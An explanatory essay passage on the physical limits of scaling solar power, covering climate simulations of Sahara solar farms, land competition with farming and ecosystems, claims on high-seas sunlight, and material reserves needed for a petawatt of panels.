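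*Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated panels on 20% and 50% of the Sahara using EC-Earth, a European model that includes the oceans, sea ice and vegetation as well as the atmosphere. With 20% cover, the desert warmed by 1.5 °C and received an extra 0.1 millimetres of rain a day. With 50% cover, it warmed by 2.5 °C and received an extra 0.4 millimetres a day. That is about 146 millimetres a year, while most of the Sahara now gets less than 100.

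The panels produced 91 TW at 20% cover and 218 TW at 50%, which are 2.2 and 3.4 doublings from today's 20 TW. Given the Sahara's area and sunlight, these figures imply a panel efficiency of about 18%. Lu and colleagues calculate that output would fall to 86 TW and 189 TW if the new plants shaded the panels as much as possible. Regularly cutting the plants back would prevent this loss.

| Simulation | Panel cover | Desert temperature | Desert rainfall | Global temperature |
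|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aixue Hu's team, without the later heat | World's deserts and cities | −2 °C | −20% | −0.34 °C |
| Aixue Hu's team, with the later heat | World's deserts and cities | | | +0.09 °C |
| Li and colleagues, with wind turbines | Whole Sahara | warmer | more than doubled | |
| Lu and colleagues | 20% of the Sahara | +1.5 °C | +0.1 mm a day | +0.16 °C |
| Lu and colleagues | 50% of the Sahara | +2.5 °C | +0.4 mm a day | +0.39 °C |

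The global warming in Lu and colleagues' two runs is about 1.8 °C for each petawatt delivered, close to the 1.6 °C that simple arithmetic gives for bright sand. The match may be partly luck. They represented the panels by prescribing a lower albedo for the desert, which cannot move heat from the Sahara to the distant cities that use the power. If they used the panels' true reflectivity, the model released the correct total amount of heat but released all of it in the desert. If they used an effective albedo, the model left out the heat from using the power, which would add about 0.13 °C at 20% cover and 0.32 °C at 50%.

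### The Amazon, the Arctic and the clouds

Panels in the Sahara could also change the weather far from Africa. The tropical rain belt tends to shift towards whichever hemisphere is gaining heat, and in Lu and colleagues' simulations it moved away from the equator. The simulated Amazon had droughts and lost forest. The Arctic warmed, and trees spread northward into the tundra. Arctic sea ice shrank by 0.7% with panels on 20% of the Sahara and by 5.3% with panels on 50%.

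The El Niño cycle, which alternately warms and cools the tropical Pacific every few years, weakened. Conditions near many coasts became more favourable to tropical cyclones. Western Sydney University's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* mentions more frequent cyclone strikes on North America and East Asia.

Jingchao Long and colleagues used EC-Earth to work out how these changes would affect solar power in other countries. pv magazine's *Covering Sahara desert with solar plants may increase cloud cover* (2024) reports that panels on 5% of the Sahara had a limited effect, mostly in North Africa and the Sahel. At 20%, the effects reached southern Europe and southern Arabia. At 50%, average annual cloud cover also increased in India, northern Asia and eastern Australia, and decreased in South Africa, much of the Americas, central Asia and north-western China.

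Solar panels in Algeria might reduce the output of a solar farm in Spain or India. According to ScienceAlert, the Middle East, eastern China and the south-western United States would also lose sunlight, while Scandinavia and the Caribbean would gain it. An international grid could balance some of these losses against the gains, but the countries that lost sunlight would probably still object.

If output scales with area, panels on 5% of the Sahara would produce about 23 TW, slightly more than all the primary power people use now. In the models, serious climate disturbances appear only after the covered area doubles two or three more times, which would take two or three years for an industry that doubles every year. At that speed, builders would cover half the desert before anyone could tell from observations whether the models were right.

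### Why the simulations disagree

Hu's team and Lu's team disagree even about whether deserts would warm or cool, mainly because they assumed different brightnesses for panels relative to the ground. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant* describes the same pattern in earlier regional studies. In one for the United States, panels cooled cities and warmed deserts. In another, for Australia, Nguyen and colleagues ran 80 simulations of arrays of about 250,000 square kilometres, with albedos of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. An albedo of 0.05 is lower than that of any ground in Australia, and albedos of 0.50 and 0.75 are higher than that of any ground there.

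An albedo of 0.25 could describe a panel that reflects 5% of sunlight and converts 20% to electricity. The higher values would require cells that convert at least half of the sunlight, which no ordinary panel does. The American study probably counts electricity as reflected light. This may also explain why it has panels raising the albedo of cities, while *Assessing the dual radiative consequences of urban PV integration*, by Zhou, Marathe and colleagues, treats rooftop panels as lowering it.

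The increase in rainfall also depends on other choices in the simulation. Li and colleagues' model represented turbines by making the ground four times as rough, which slows the wind and helps air to rise, so panels alone would have brought less rain. According to *20% of US electricity from wind will have limited impacts*, the model divided the atmosphere into only 8 layers, used a grid of squares about 3.75 degrees (roughly 400 kilometres) across, and did not simulate the ocean. More detailed simulations of turbines in the eastern United States produced much smaller changes in rainfall. But the ground there is already green, so the feedback between sand, rain and plants would have little effect.

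The direct effects are the most reliable results. Darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and a warmer Sahara very likely gets more rain, as it did in the past. The distant effects are much less certain, because the results for the Amazon, the Arctic and cloud cover all come from one model, EC-Earth, and from overlapping groups of researchers, and models often disagree about how far rain belts shift. Lu and colleagues also note that they left out desert dust, which reflects sunlight and carries nutrients to the Amazon. A Sahara covered with panels and grass would release less dust, which could worsen the damage to the forest.

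Changes in vegetation also affect the climate through carbon. New plants in the Sahel would take up carbon dioxide, and dying trees in the Amazon would release it. *Impacts of large-scale Saharan solar farms on the global terrestrial carbon cycle* (Power, Lu and Zhang, 2023) simulates this exchange because it could offset part of the benefit of replacing fossil fuels.

### Heat from dark panels against avoided carbon dioxide

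As long as solar panels replace fossil fuels, they prevent far more warming than they cause by darkening the ground. Gregory Nemet, an energy researcher, calculated in 2009 that the avoided carbon dioxide would reduce radiative forcing by about 30 times as much as the darker ground would increase it. He also warned that the benefit would be considerably smaller if the panels were inefficient or replaced fairly clean power.

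Stern and colleagues calculated how long solar panels take to make up for darkening the ground. The darkening happens once, when the panels are installed, but the carbon dioxide emissions they avoid add up every year. At the Israeli site, the avoided emissions made up for the darkening after 2.5 years if the panels replaced the world's average mix of fossil fuels, 1.4 years if they replaced coal and 3.6 years if they replaced gas. At sites in Germany and Panama, where the ground is already darker, it took less than a year. Trees also darken the desert, and they store carbon slowly, so a forest planted in the dry regions would take 94 to 185 years to make up for its darkening.

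The 2.5-year figure is probably too long for a new solar farm, even in a bright desert. Stern and colleagues assume that all the light the desert reflects escapes to space, and correcting for this reduces the time to about 2 years. Replacing panels that convert 12% of sunlight to electricity with ones that convert 20% reduces it further, to about 14 months. Over a 30-year life, the more efficient panels would avoid roughly 25 times as much forcing as they caused, which is close to Nemet's estimate.

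A calculation for the whole world gives an even shorter time. If desert panels supplied 10 TW of electricity, perhaps enough to replace all fossil fuels, they would add about 11 TW of heat, or 0.02 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Rising carbon dioxide now adds about 0.03 watts per square metre every year, so avoiding that rise would offset the panels' heat in less than nine months.

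Darkening on that scale would also not stand out from other changes in the land. *Radiative forcing reduced by early twenty-first century increase in land albedo* calculates that the world's land became slightly brighter between 2001 and 2020, which produced a forcing of −0.142 watts per square metre. To cancel that, panels on Saharan sand would have to generate about 67 TW, 20 times the electricity people use now. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* (2024) describes the effect of existing panels on land albedo as small.

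This comparison stops being useful once solar power has replaced all fossil fuels. Every panel added after that adds heat without preventing any carbon dioxide emissions, unless it powers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. A robot economy would pass that point at about 10 TW of solar electricity, and nearly all of its growth towards a petawatt would come afterwards.

### Panels over most of the land

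The same arithmetic gives the rough forcing that would result if solar film covered all land except Greenland and Antarctica. The areas and albedos below are round figures, and the output is for a continuous film, before losses in storage and transmission.

| Kind of land | Area (million km²) | Albedo | Panel output | Added heat | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara and Arabia | 12 | 0.35 | 0.6 PW | 0.7 PW | 1.0 °C |
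| Other deserts and dry land | 22 | 0.25 | 1.0 PW | 0.7 PW | 1.0 °C |
| Grassland, savannah and farmland | 58 | 0.20 | 2.1 PW | 1.0 PW | 1.5 °C |
| Forest | 41 | 0.12 | 1.3 PW | 0.2 PW | 0.3 °C |
| Total | 133 | | 5.0 PW | 2.6 PW | 3.8 °C |

A forcing of 2.6 PW is 5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, somewhat more than the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. It would warm the planet by about 3 to 5 °C, given the likely range of climate sensitivity. Reactors that delivered the same 5 PW would release 15 PW of heat, enough to make much of the planet uninhabitable.

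The true figure for panels could be higher or lower. Clouds over wet regions would stop more of the reflected light than assumed in the table, so the panels would add less heat there. But panels kept clear of snow would make northern land much darker in spring, which would add more. The table also leaves out the carbon dioxide from clearing the forests and the effects on rainfall of removing most of the world's plants. Those would probably do more harm than the panels' heat.

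Where solar panels are built affects warming almost as much as how much power they produce. Panels built only in deserts would add 1 PW of heat, or 1.5 °C of warming, at an output of about 1.1 PW. Panels on grassland and farmland could produce about 2.1 PW, nearly twice as much, for the same warming. Panels on the sea could produce up to 13 PW with almost no added heat, but they would stop much of the evaporation that supplies the world's rain.

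## Competition for land between solar power, farming and ecosystems

Solar panels add the least heat on farmland, grassland and forest, which is also where they would displace the most food and wildlife. Deserts could avoid this conflict at first, because solar film producing the 20 TW the world uses today would fit on half a million square kilometres of desert, an area the size of Spain. Panels producing 1 PW would fill most of the world's deserts, or spread far beyond them if builders spaced the panels as they do now.

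### How people use the land now

*Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that the world had 16 million square kilometres of cropland, 32 million of pasture and 40.5 million of forest in 2023. Other land, including deserts, glaciers and cities, covered 41.5 million. From 2001 to 2023, cropland grew by 5% and pasture shrank by 4%.

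These categories don't show how heavily people use the land. In *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) combined satellite maps with farming and forestry statistics to estimate the *human appropriation of net primary production*. This is the plant growth that people harvest or destroy while harvesting, plus any growth lost because farms and cities have replaced natural vegetation.

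| Land use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Share of land | Share of potential plant growth that people take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 12% | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 36% | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 15% | 11% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 1% | 83% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 36% | 0% |
| Total | 131.6 | | 19% |

The 83% for built-up land comes from the carbon flows that Matej and colleagues report. They print 20%, which does not match those flows.

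One estimate of the world's grazing land is 15 million square kilometres larger than FAO's figure for pasture, mostly because it includes open woodland and other land that official statistics don't count as pasture. Some dry land that looks empty on a map therefore feeds livestock.

Without people, land plants would fix about 62 billion tonnes of carbon a year. People take 11.7 billion tonnes of that, or about 19%. This is a flow of about 15 TW, equal to three-quarters of the primary power that industry uses. Older estimates of the human share are higher. The Journalist's Resource describes a study that put it at 25% and projected 27 to 29% by 2050 in three of its scenarios. The newer figure is probably lower because it assumes that farmland produces nearly as much plant growth as the natural vegetation it replaced. In Asia, irrigated and fertilised crops produce more than that vegetation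 did.

*How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) argues that plant growth on land is already at its natural limit, so whatever people take leaves less for other species. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vegetation model to estimate where people have taken or disrupted too much for ecosystems to stay intact. It estimates that 60% of the world's land is past the local threshold and 38% is at high risk of degradation.

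Cheap energy could raise the natural limit. Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that solar-powered desalination could make the Sahara habitable. Desalinating enough water to cover the ground half a metre deep each year, and pumping it inland, would take very roughly 0.3 watts per square metre. Solar film producing 40 watts per square metre could therefore supply the power to water about a hundred times its own area, though the project would also need pipes and a way to dispose of the salt.

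### How much land the panels need

The next table compares the area needed by a continuous film with the area needed at the 2019 density of American solar farms with tracking panels. The world has about 34 million square kilometres of desert and other dry land.

| Panel output | Doublings from 20 TW | Film, 40 W/m² (million km²) | Share of deserts and dry land | Tracking farms, 11 W/m² (million km²) | Share of deserts and dry land |
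|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 5% |
| 100 TW | 2.3 | 2.5 | 7% | 9.1 | 27% |
| 1 PW | 5.6 | 25 | 74% | 91 | 270% |

Supplying the same power day and night with iron-air batteries and a long power line would take about 1.5 times as much land. But deserts are sunnier than the site that the 40-watt figure comes from, so film there could produce 1 PW on about 21 million square kilometres.

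At lower power densities, solar power needs much more land. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could detect solar panels on other planets, uses Miller and Keith's figure of 5.4 watts per square metre. At that density, panels would have to cover 2.4% of all land to supply the world's 2022 energy use, and panels covering an area the size of Africa would supply 185 TW. Film covering the same area would produce 1,400 TW.

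FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021* (2023) lists 1.65 million square kilometres of cropland as temporarily fallow. At the power density of solar farms that track the sun, this land could produce 18 TW, almost as much as today's primary power, but farmers need to leave some of it fallow to restore the soil.

If solar output doubled every year, the last doubling before 1 PW would cover 12.5 million square kilometres with film in a single year. That is more than a hundred times the area that people now deforest in a year, which FAO (2025) puts at 10.9 million hectares, or 109,000 square kilometres.

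### What a hectare earns

In a market, land tends to go to whoever can pay the most. A solar farm with panels that track the sun generates about 960 megawatt-hours per hectare each year. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a typical price for power from new solar farms, that brings in about $39,000. Wheat yields an average of about 3.7 tonnes per hectare, worth about $740 at around $200 a tonne. Farmland of all kinds produces an average of almost $900 per hectare, according to FAO. Pasture earns far less, and American ranchers rent it for about $40 per hectare.

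A solar developer can pay less for land than its revenue suggests, because nearly all of that revenue goes to equipment. At 70 cents per watt, the panels and wiring on a hectare cost about $410,000, and financing and maintaining them costs roughly $38,000 a year. But even a profit of $1 per megawatt-hour would come to $960 per hectare a year, which is more than a wheat farmer's revenue from the same area, so developers can usually outbid farmers for the sites they want.

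Cheaper electricity narrows the gap:

| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly revenue per hectare, tracking farm | Yearly revenue per hectare, film |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $39,000 | $140,000 |
| $4 | $3,900 | $14,000 |
| $0.40 | $390 | $1,400 |
| $0.04 | $39 | $140 |

A tracking solar farm would earn less than wheat only if the price of electricity fell below about 77 cents, which is 5.7 halvings from $40. For film, the price would have to fall below 21 cents, or 7.6 halvings. Both thresholds are calculated with the price of wheat held constant, although robots would probably make farming cheaper too.

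As long as empty desert remains, competition should keep the price of electricity close to the cost of producing it there. Solar panels on farmland can earn more than panels in the desert only if the site has an advantage, usually being close to people who need the power. If bringing power from the desert costs $5 per megawatt-hour, an equally sunny site next to a city can earn up to $4,800 more per hectare. A developer might therefore replace a wheat field with panels even though plenty of desert is unused.

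*MENA Compared to Europe* (2020) models the effect of government limits on the land available for wind and solar farms. Cutting the available share from 10% to 2% raises the cost of electricity by up to 47% in the Middle East and North Africa and 25% in Europe. Solar power replaces some wind power because it needs less land for the same output. If solar panels and batteries are cheap, the restriction doesn't raise costs in the Middle East and North Africa, because solar already dominates there. Cheap panels make it easier to protect land, at least while total demand remains modest.

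### Could machines outbid people for food?

Once panels had filled the deserts, industry would want farmland for its sunlight. If panels were nearly free by then, most of the revenue from electricity would go to landowners, and food prices would have to rise until farmers could pay the same rent. If panels earned $14,000 per hectare a year, wheat would have to sell for about $3,800 a tonne to earn as much, and the 250 kilograms that could feed one person for a year would cost $950. At $140,000 per hectare, the same wheat would cost $9,500, more than most people in the world now live on in a year.

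Machine owners might be willing to pay such prices. A megawatt-hour would run a 20-watt computer as capable as a human brain for 50,000 hours. Even at one cent an hour, that work would be worth $500. Shulman expects machine labour to become very cheap for this reason, and told 80,000 Hours that the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time would fall at least ten-thousandfold relative to the price of a piece of toast. The higher relative price of food would matter little to people who owned shares in the machines, but people who had lived on wages could be in serious trouble.

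Growing bacteria for food could reduce the competition for land. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, which machines can make from water using electricity, and companies already sell protein powder made this way. If a fifth of the electrical energy ended up in the food, one person's diet would take about 600 watts, which solar film could produce on 15 square metres. Wheat with the same calories needs about 700 square metres. Feeding everyone on bacteria would take 120,000 square kilometres of film, slightly less than the area of Greece. But many people would hate the idea of living mainly on bacteria, and nobody has shown that they could.

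People who own land can't be priced out in the same way, because they collect the higher rent. The world has about 1.6 hectares of land per person outside Antarctica, and feeding a person now takes about 0.6 hectares, most of it pasture. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) proposes giving each person an equal share of the sun's output, one nine-billionth. The post concedes that such legal obstacles could do more harm than good while solar power is still small. Land ownership is very unequal, so equal shares would require a huge transfer from present owners.

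A tax on land rent could pay for people's food without reducing the amount of land, but it would neither stop solar panels from spreading nor protect ecosystems. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* argues that the world economy has built up machines and skills while depleting nature. Wild species can't bid for land, so they depend on governments or charities to pay for it or restrict its use.

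Zoning would protect farms and ecosystems directly, and a fast-growing industry would reach its land limit only slightly sooner. Keeping solar film off all cropland would reduce the land's potential output from about 5 PW to 4.4 PW, a loss of less than a fifth of a doubling. Sparing all farmland, grassland and forest would leave 1.6 PW from the deserts, a loss of 1.6 doublings. An industry that doubled every year would then reach the limit 20 months sooner.

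Enforcing that limit would be harder, because the land would be worth most just as industry reached the limit. Countries with little desert would also have much less room to grow than Algeria or Australia, so they might refuse to accept the same rule.

### Growing crops under panels

Farmers can grow crops or graze animals among panels, a practice called *agrivoltaics*. It works best where plants get more sun than they can use. In an Arizona experiment that Greg Barron-Gafford and colleagues published in 2019, chiltepin peppers under panels produced three times as much fruit as those in the open, and tomatoes produced twice as much. Jalapeños produced about the same amount but lost 65% less water. Evaporation from the plants also cooled the panels, which makes them slightly more efficient.

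In cooler places, the effect of panels on crop yields depends on the weather. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems mounted solar panels high above a field near Lake Constance in southern Germany. In 2017, wheat and potatoes under the panels yielded almost a fifth less than in the open. During the hot, dry summer of 2018, wheat yielded 3% more and potatoes 11% more. A 2022 review of shading experiments by Moritz Laub and colleagues found that berries and fruiting vegetables tolerate moderate shade well, while maize, one of the world's largest crops, suffers badly.

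In an Oregon trial published in 2021, pasture with solar panels grew 38% less grass than open pasture, but lambs gained weight about as fast on both.

Agrivoltaics also makes solar farms more popular, according to a study of public opinion cited in *Beyond Prime Farmland* (2025). But crops need gaps between the panels, so agrivoltaics can't use a continuous film. Tracking panels on all the world's farmland, at their present spacing, would produce about 0.5 PW, or 4.7 doublings from 20 TW. Farmers would still lose part of the harvest, and raised panels need more metal for their frames than panels on the ground. Sharing land with crops would probably be useful for a robot economy's first few doublings and too limiting after that.

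### Wildlife and carbon

Whether a solar farm harms wildlife depends largely on what was on the land before. In 2021, biologists moved 139 desert tortoises to make way for the Yellow Pine solar project in Nevada, and within weeks predators, probably badgers, killed about 30 of them. At another solar plant in the Mojave Desert, Steven Grodsky and Rebecca Hernandez found in 2020 that bulldozing and mowing the ground had badly harmed cacti and yuccas. Desert plants grow slowly, so the damage could last for decades.

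Leroy Walston and colleagues studied two solar farms on former farmland in Minnesota that had been planted with native grasses and flowers. Within five years of planting, the number of insects tripled and the number of native bees rose twentyfold. The study covered only these two sites, and most of the improvement probably came from the planting, which would have worked without panels. Still, the results suggest that a solar farm can be better for insects than a field of maize.

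Protecting one habitat can push development into another. *Land Use Trade-offs in Decarbonization of Electricity Generation in the American West* (2022) finds that keeping solar farms off shrubland moves more of them onto grassland, and vice versa. In India, almost 7% of solar development was in habitats important for both biodiversity and carbon storage, according to *An Artificial Intelligence Dataset for Solar Energy Locations in India* (2022). That share could rise if developers run out of easier sites.

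Clearing land also releases carbon. Dirk-Jan van de Ven and colleagues calculated in 2021 that if solar power supplied 25 to 80% of electricity in the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea by 2050, it would occupy 0.5 to 5% of their land. The resulting changes in land use, including the clearing of forests elsewhere to replace lost farmland, would release up to 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

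This range is plausible. The trees on a hectare of dense forest hold very roughly 150 tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A solar farm with tracking panels on that hectare would generate about 29,000 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Clearing the trees would therefore add about 19 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with around 1,000 grams emitted by coal power.

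Even a petawatt of solar power could therefore have low emissions per unit of electricity and still destroy a great deal of forest. The world's forests hold around 300 billion tonnes of carbon in living plants. Releasing all of it would warm the planet by about 0.5 °C, somewhat more than the warming from the heat that panels would add if they replaced the forests.

### Early disputes over land

Solar farms already cause political conflict, although they take up very little land. The world's panels generate about 0.3 TW. At the density of tracking farms, they would cover 27,000 square kilometres, or 0.02% of Earth's land. *Countries across the world use more land for golf courses than wind or solar energy* (2024) compares these land uses.

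In August 2025, the US Department of Agriculture said it would stop funding solar panels on productive farmland. That October, the US government cancelled its joint environmental review of Esmeralda 7, a group of solar projects planned for about 480 square kilometres of public desert in Nevada. Conservationists had objected to the loss of habitat. The Trump administration is hostile to solar power in general, so concern about land may not have been the main reason for either decision.

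Still, Esmeralda 7 shows that people may oppose solar projects even in a thinly populated desert. A petawatt of solar film would cover about 50,000 times as much land as this project.

Much of the land that seems available also lacks clear legal owners. CIRAD's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) warns that renewable energy, biofuels, conservation and carbon offsets are adding to the pressure on land whose users have no formal rights. It also cites an estimate that countries' climate pledges would require nearly 12 million square kilometres to remove carbon from the air, mostly by growing trees. Solar film on the same area would produce about 480 TW. Herders without title to their land would find it hard to resist either trees or solar film, so opposition may limit industry less on such land than in Nevada.

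### Sunlight outside national territory

Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that states claim less than half of the planet's surface. He expects natural resources to become the main basis of economic and military power once machines can do all the work. A state with a head start in robotics could then occupy unclaimed areas and keep its advantage even after its rivals had caught up in technology.

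The size of that advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose two states fill the open ocean with panels and one starts a year earlier. If both double their panels every year, the leader will have twice as many as its rival and end up with two-thirds of the area. If both double every month, it will have 4,096 times as many and end up with nearly everything.

Oceans matter far more as sites for solar power than Antarctica, which receives perhaps 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface and is dark for months each year. Panels there would absorb sunlight that the snow now reflects, adding about 3 watts of heat per watt delivered, as much as a nuclear plant. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 puts all territorial claims on hold.

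States have more control over the sea than Shulman's description suggests. Under the law of the sea, coastal states control energy production in zones extending up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, although they do not own the water. These zones cover about 39% of the ocean. Together with land outside Antarctica, they make up slightly more than half of the Earth's surface.

The remaining 61% of the ocean, the *high seas*, could produce about 8 PW. No state may claim sovereignty there, but any state may build installations if it gives due regard to other users. The rules set no explicit limit on how much of the high seas one state may cover, presumably because nobody expected a state to try to cover most of it. A treaty on biodiversity in the high seas came into force in January 2026. It allows its members to create protected areas and requires environmental assessments, but it binds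 only states that join.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a very rich society could choose to leave the oceans empty. He exaggerated in calling them "dead" on the grounds that nutrients sink and most surface water supports little life. Ocean plants and algae account for about half of the world's photosynthesis, although they are spread thinly over a much larger area than land plants. Leaving the high seas free of panels would reduce the combined potential of land and sea from about 18 PW to 10 PW. An industry that doubled every year would reach 10 PW ten months before it reached 18 PW.

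## Human-made mass and the supply of materials

Panels, factories and robots on this scale would take far more material than people now mine. Ordinary rock is so abundant that ten doublings of industry would not use it up, but Binder's solar film contains a few elements so scarce that known reserves would run out in less than two doublings.

### Weighing everything people have made

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of human-made objects with that of all living things. It defines *anthropogenic mass* as the mass of the solid objects that people have made and still use, such as buildings, roads and machines. This excludes rubbish, demolished buildings, and soil or rock that people have only moved.

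Elhacham and colleagues took their figures from accounts of how much material enters the world economy each year and how much leaves it as waste. The difference is added to the mass of objects in use. The accounts run from 1900, when that mass was about 35 billion tonnes, to 2015. For later years, the researchers assumed that growth continued at the pace of the last five years in the data.

The estimate for living things starts from seven maps of plant life, which give an average of 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Other organisms, mostly bacteria and fungi, make up about a tenth of all living matter. Multiplying the total carbon by 2.25 gives a dry weight of about 1.1 trillion tonnes.

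Human-made mass overtook the dry mass of all living things in about 2020, with a standard error of six years. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of living mass, which is accurate to within 16%, compared with 6% for human-made mass. The date also depends on using dry weight, which leaves out the water that makes up half of living matter.

| Human-made mass | Living mass | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
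| Objects in use | Dry | 2020 ± 6 |
| Objects in use and waste | Dry | 2013 ± 5 |
| Objects in use | Wet | 2037 ± 10 |
| Objects in use and waste | Wet | 2031 ± 9 |
| Objects in use and carbon dioxide added to the air | Dry | 1996 |
| Objects in use, earthworks, dredging and mine waste | Dry | 1975 |

Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that everything people have made or reshaped weighs about 30 trillion tonnes. This total is much larger than those based on narrower definitions because it includes farm soil, the ground under cities and the sea floor that trawlers have scraped.

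Elhacham and colleagues say human-made mass has doubled roughly every 20 years over the past century. Its growth from 35 billion tonnes to 1.1 trillion over 120 years is five doublings, or one every 24 years. At the end of their data, it was growing by 30 billion tonnes a year. Divided among everyone on Earth, that is more than a person's body weight each every week. If it has kept growing at a similar pace, it is now about 1.3 trillion tonnes.

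Nothing in particular happens when human-made mass equals biomass, because people make most objects from rock, not from living things. Elhacham and colleagues themselves call the comparison symbolic, though a blog post from the Cary Institute, an American centre for ecological research, treats the crossover as a sign that growth is nearing its limits. The comparison does show how large industry has become relative to the living world, which industry has also helped to shrink. People have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began.

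The top kilometre of the world's land weighs about 400,000 trillion tonnes, so human-made mass could double 18 times before it weighed as much. Space would run out much sooner. After ten doublings from 1.1 trillion tonnes, human-made mass would be enough to cover all land with a slab of concrete three metres thick.

### How much people dig up each year

People extract material much faster than the stock of objects grows. The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a UN Environment Programme report, puts world extraction at 106 billion tonnes a year, up from 30 billion in 1970, and projects 160 billion by 2060. Down To Earth dates the 106 billion to 2020 but also gives 100 billion for that year, so the higher figure is probably for a later year.

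About half of this material is sand, gravel and other minerals for building. Crops, wood and animal feed make up roughly a quarter, and fossil fuels and metal ores make up the rest. People soon eat or burn much of it, and some of it replaces worn-out objects, so the stock grows by far less than 106 billion tonnes a year.

The next table shows what would happen if extraction doubled along with power use. A robot economy would burn little coal and grow little food, but it would build much more, so it would extract materials in different proportions.

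| Yearly flow | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Sediment that rivers carry to the sea | about 13 |
| Extraction now | 106 |
| Extraction after 5 doublings | 3,400 |
| Water in all the world's rivers | 38,000 |
| Extraction after 10 doublings | 109,000 |

People already move far more material than rivers do, even excluding what they move but never use. Anthony Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2018 that mining, earthworks and dredging shifted 316 billion tonnes in 2015, about 24 times the sediment that major rivers delivered to the sea.

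After ten doublings, industry would remove the equivalent of 27 centimetres of rock from all land every year. The top kilometre would last 3,700 years, but nobody could live on land that was being mined that fast. Industry is unlikely to reach this level, because ten doublings would take power use to 20 PW, several times what panels on land could supply. At 6 PW, the same ratio of material to power gives about 32,000 billion tonnes a year, equivalent to 8 centimetres of rock.

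### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

*Reserves* are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, while *resources* also include known or likely deposits that might become worth mining. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) compares reserves to a working inventory. Mining companies have little reason to pay for detailed exploration of ore they won't need for decades.

The world's copper reserves, for example, rose from about 280 million tonnes in 1970 to 980 million in 2024, although mines have produced 712 million tonnes since 1970. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, adds that identified resources contained 1.5 billion tonnes in 2015, and that undiscovered deposits probably held another 3.5 billion.

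Present copper reserves would last 43 years at the 2025 mining rate of 23 million tonnes a year. If output doubled every year, they would last about five and a half years, and all 5 billion tonnes of resources would last less than eight. Explorers have kept reserves growing for half a century, but they have never had to find that much copper so quickly.

Ordinary rock, which is not counted in the resources, contains about 30 grams of copper per tonne. The top kilometre of land therefore holds some 12 trillion tonnes of copper, 2,400 times the resources. Nobody mines it, because miners would have to dig up and crush over 30,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

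A typical copper ore today contains about 0.5% copper, so a tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of ore. Suppose mining and grinding take 0.12 gigajoules per tonne of ore, and smelting and refining take 13 gigajoules per tonne of copper. These round figures match Binder's estimate of 37 gigajoules per tonne of copper. If g is the *grade*, the share of copper in the ore, then

energy per tonne of copper = 13 + 0.12/g gigajoules.

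| Grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 t | 19 GJ |
| 0.5% | 200 t | 37 GJ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 t | 133 GJ |
| 0.003% (ordinary rock) | 33,000 t | 4,000 GJ |

At high grades, most of the energy goes into smelting, so a somewhat poorer ore makes little difference. At low grades, energy use rises almost in proportion to the amount of rock processed. The energy figure in the last row is probably much too low. In the 1970s, the geologist Brian Skinner pointed out that the copper in ordinary rock is mostly scattered through other minerals as single atoms. Grinding can't separate these atoms, so a plant would have to break down the rock chemically.

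### What a petawatt of solar power would need

Binder calculated how much of each element a minimal solar power system would contain, including the film, the wiring, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. Comparing these amounts with the reserves shows how much power the system could deliver before it used up each reserve.

| Element | Needed for 1 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from 20 TW |
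|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | unknown | 60 TW | 1.6 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 90,000, in seawater | 70 TW | 1.8 |
| Tin | 12 | 6 | unknown | 480 TW | 4.6 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,500 identified | 1.1 PW | 5.8 |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1.6 PW | 6.3 |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3.2 PW | 7.3 |
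| Zinc | 21 | 240 | 1,900 | 11 PW | 9.2 |

Binder concludes that reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 TW and those of tin near 1 PW, and that copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land. The conclusion about copper depends on undiscovered deposits. Identified copper resources would run out at 1.7 PW. Adding the 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered copper raises the limit to 5.7 PW, which is more than film on all land could deliver after battery losses.

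Nickel deserves more attention than Binder gives it. The batteries use it in one electrode, and 1.35 PW would require all 350 million tonnes of known resources on land. Metallic nodules on the Pacific seabed hold a few hundred million tonnes more. The figure for tin may also be too low, because it matches the amount in the film's contact layers alone, and perovskites that absorb infrared usually contain tin too.

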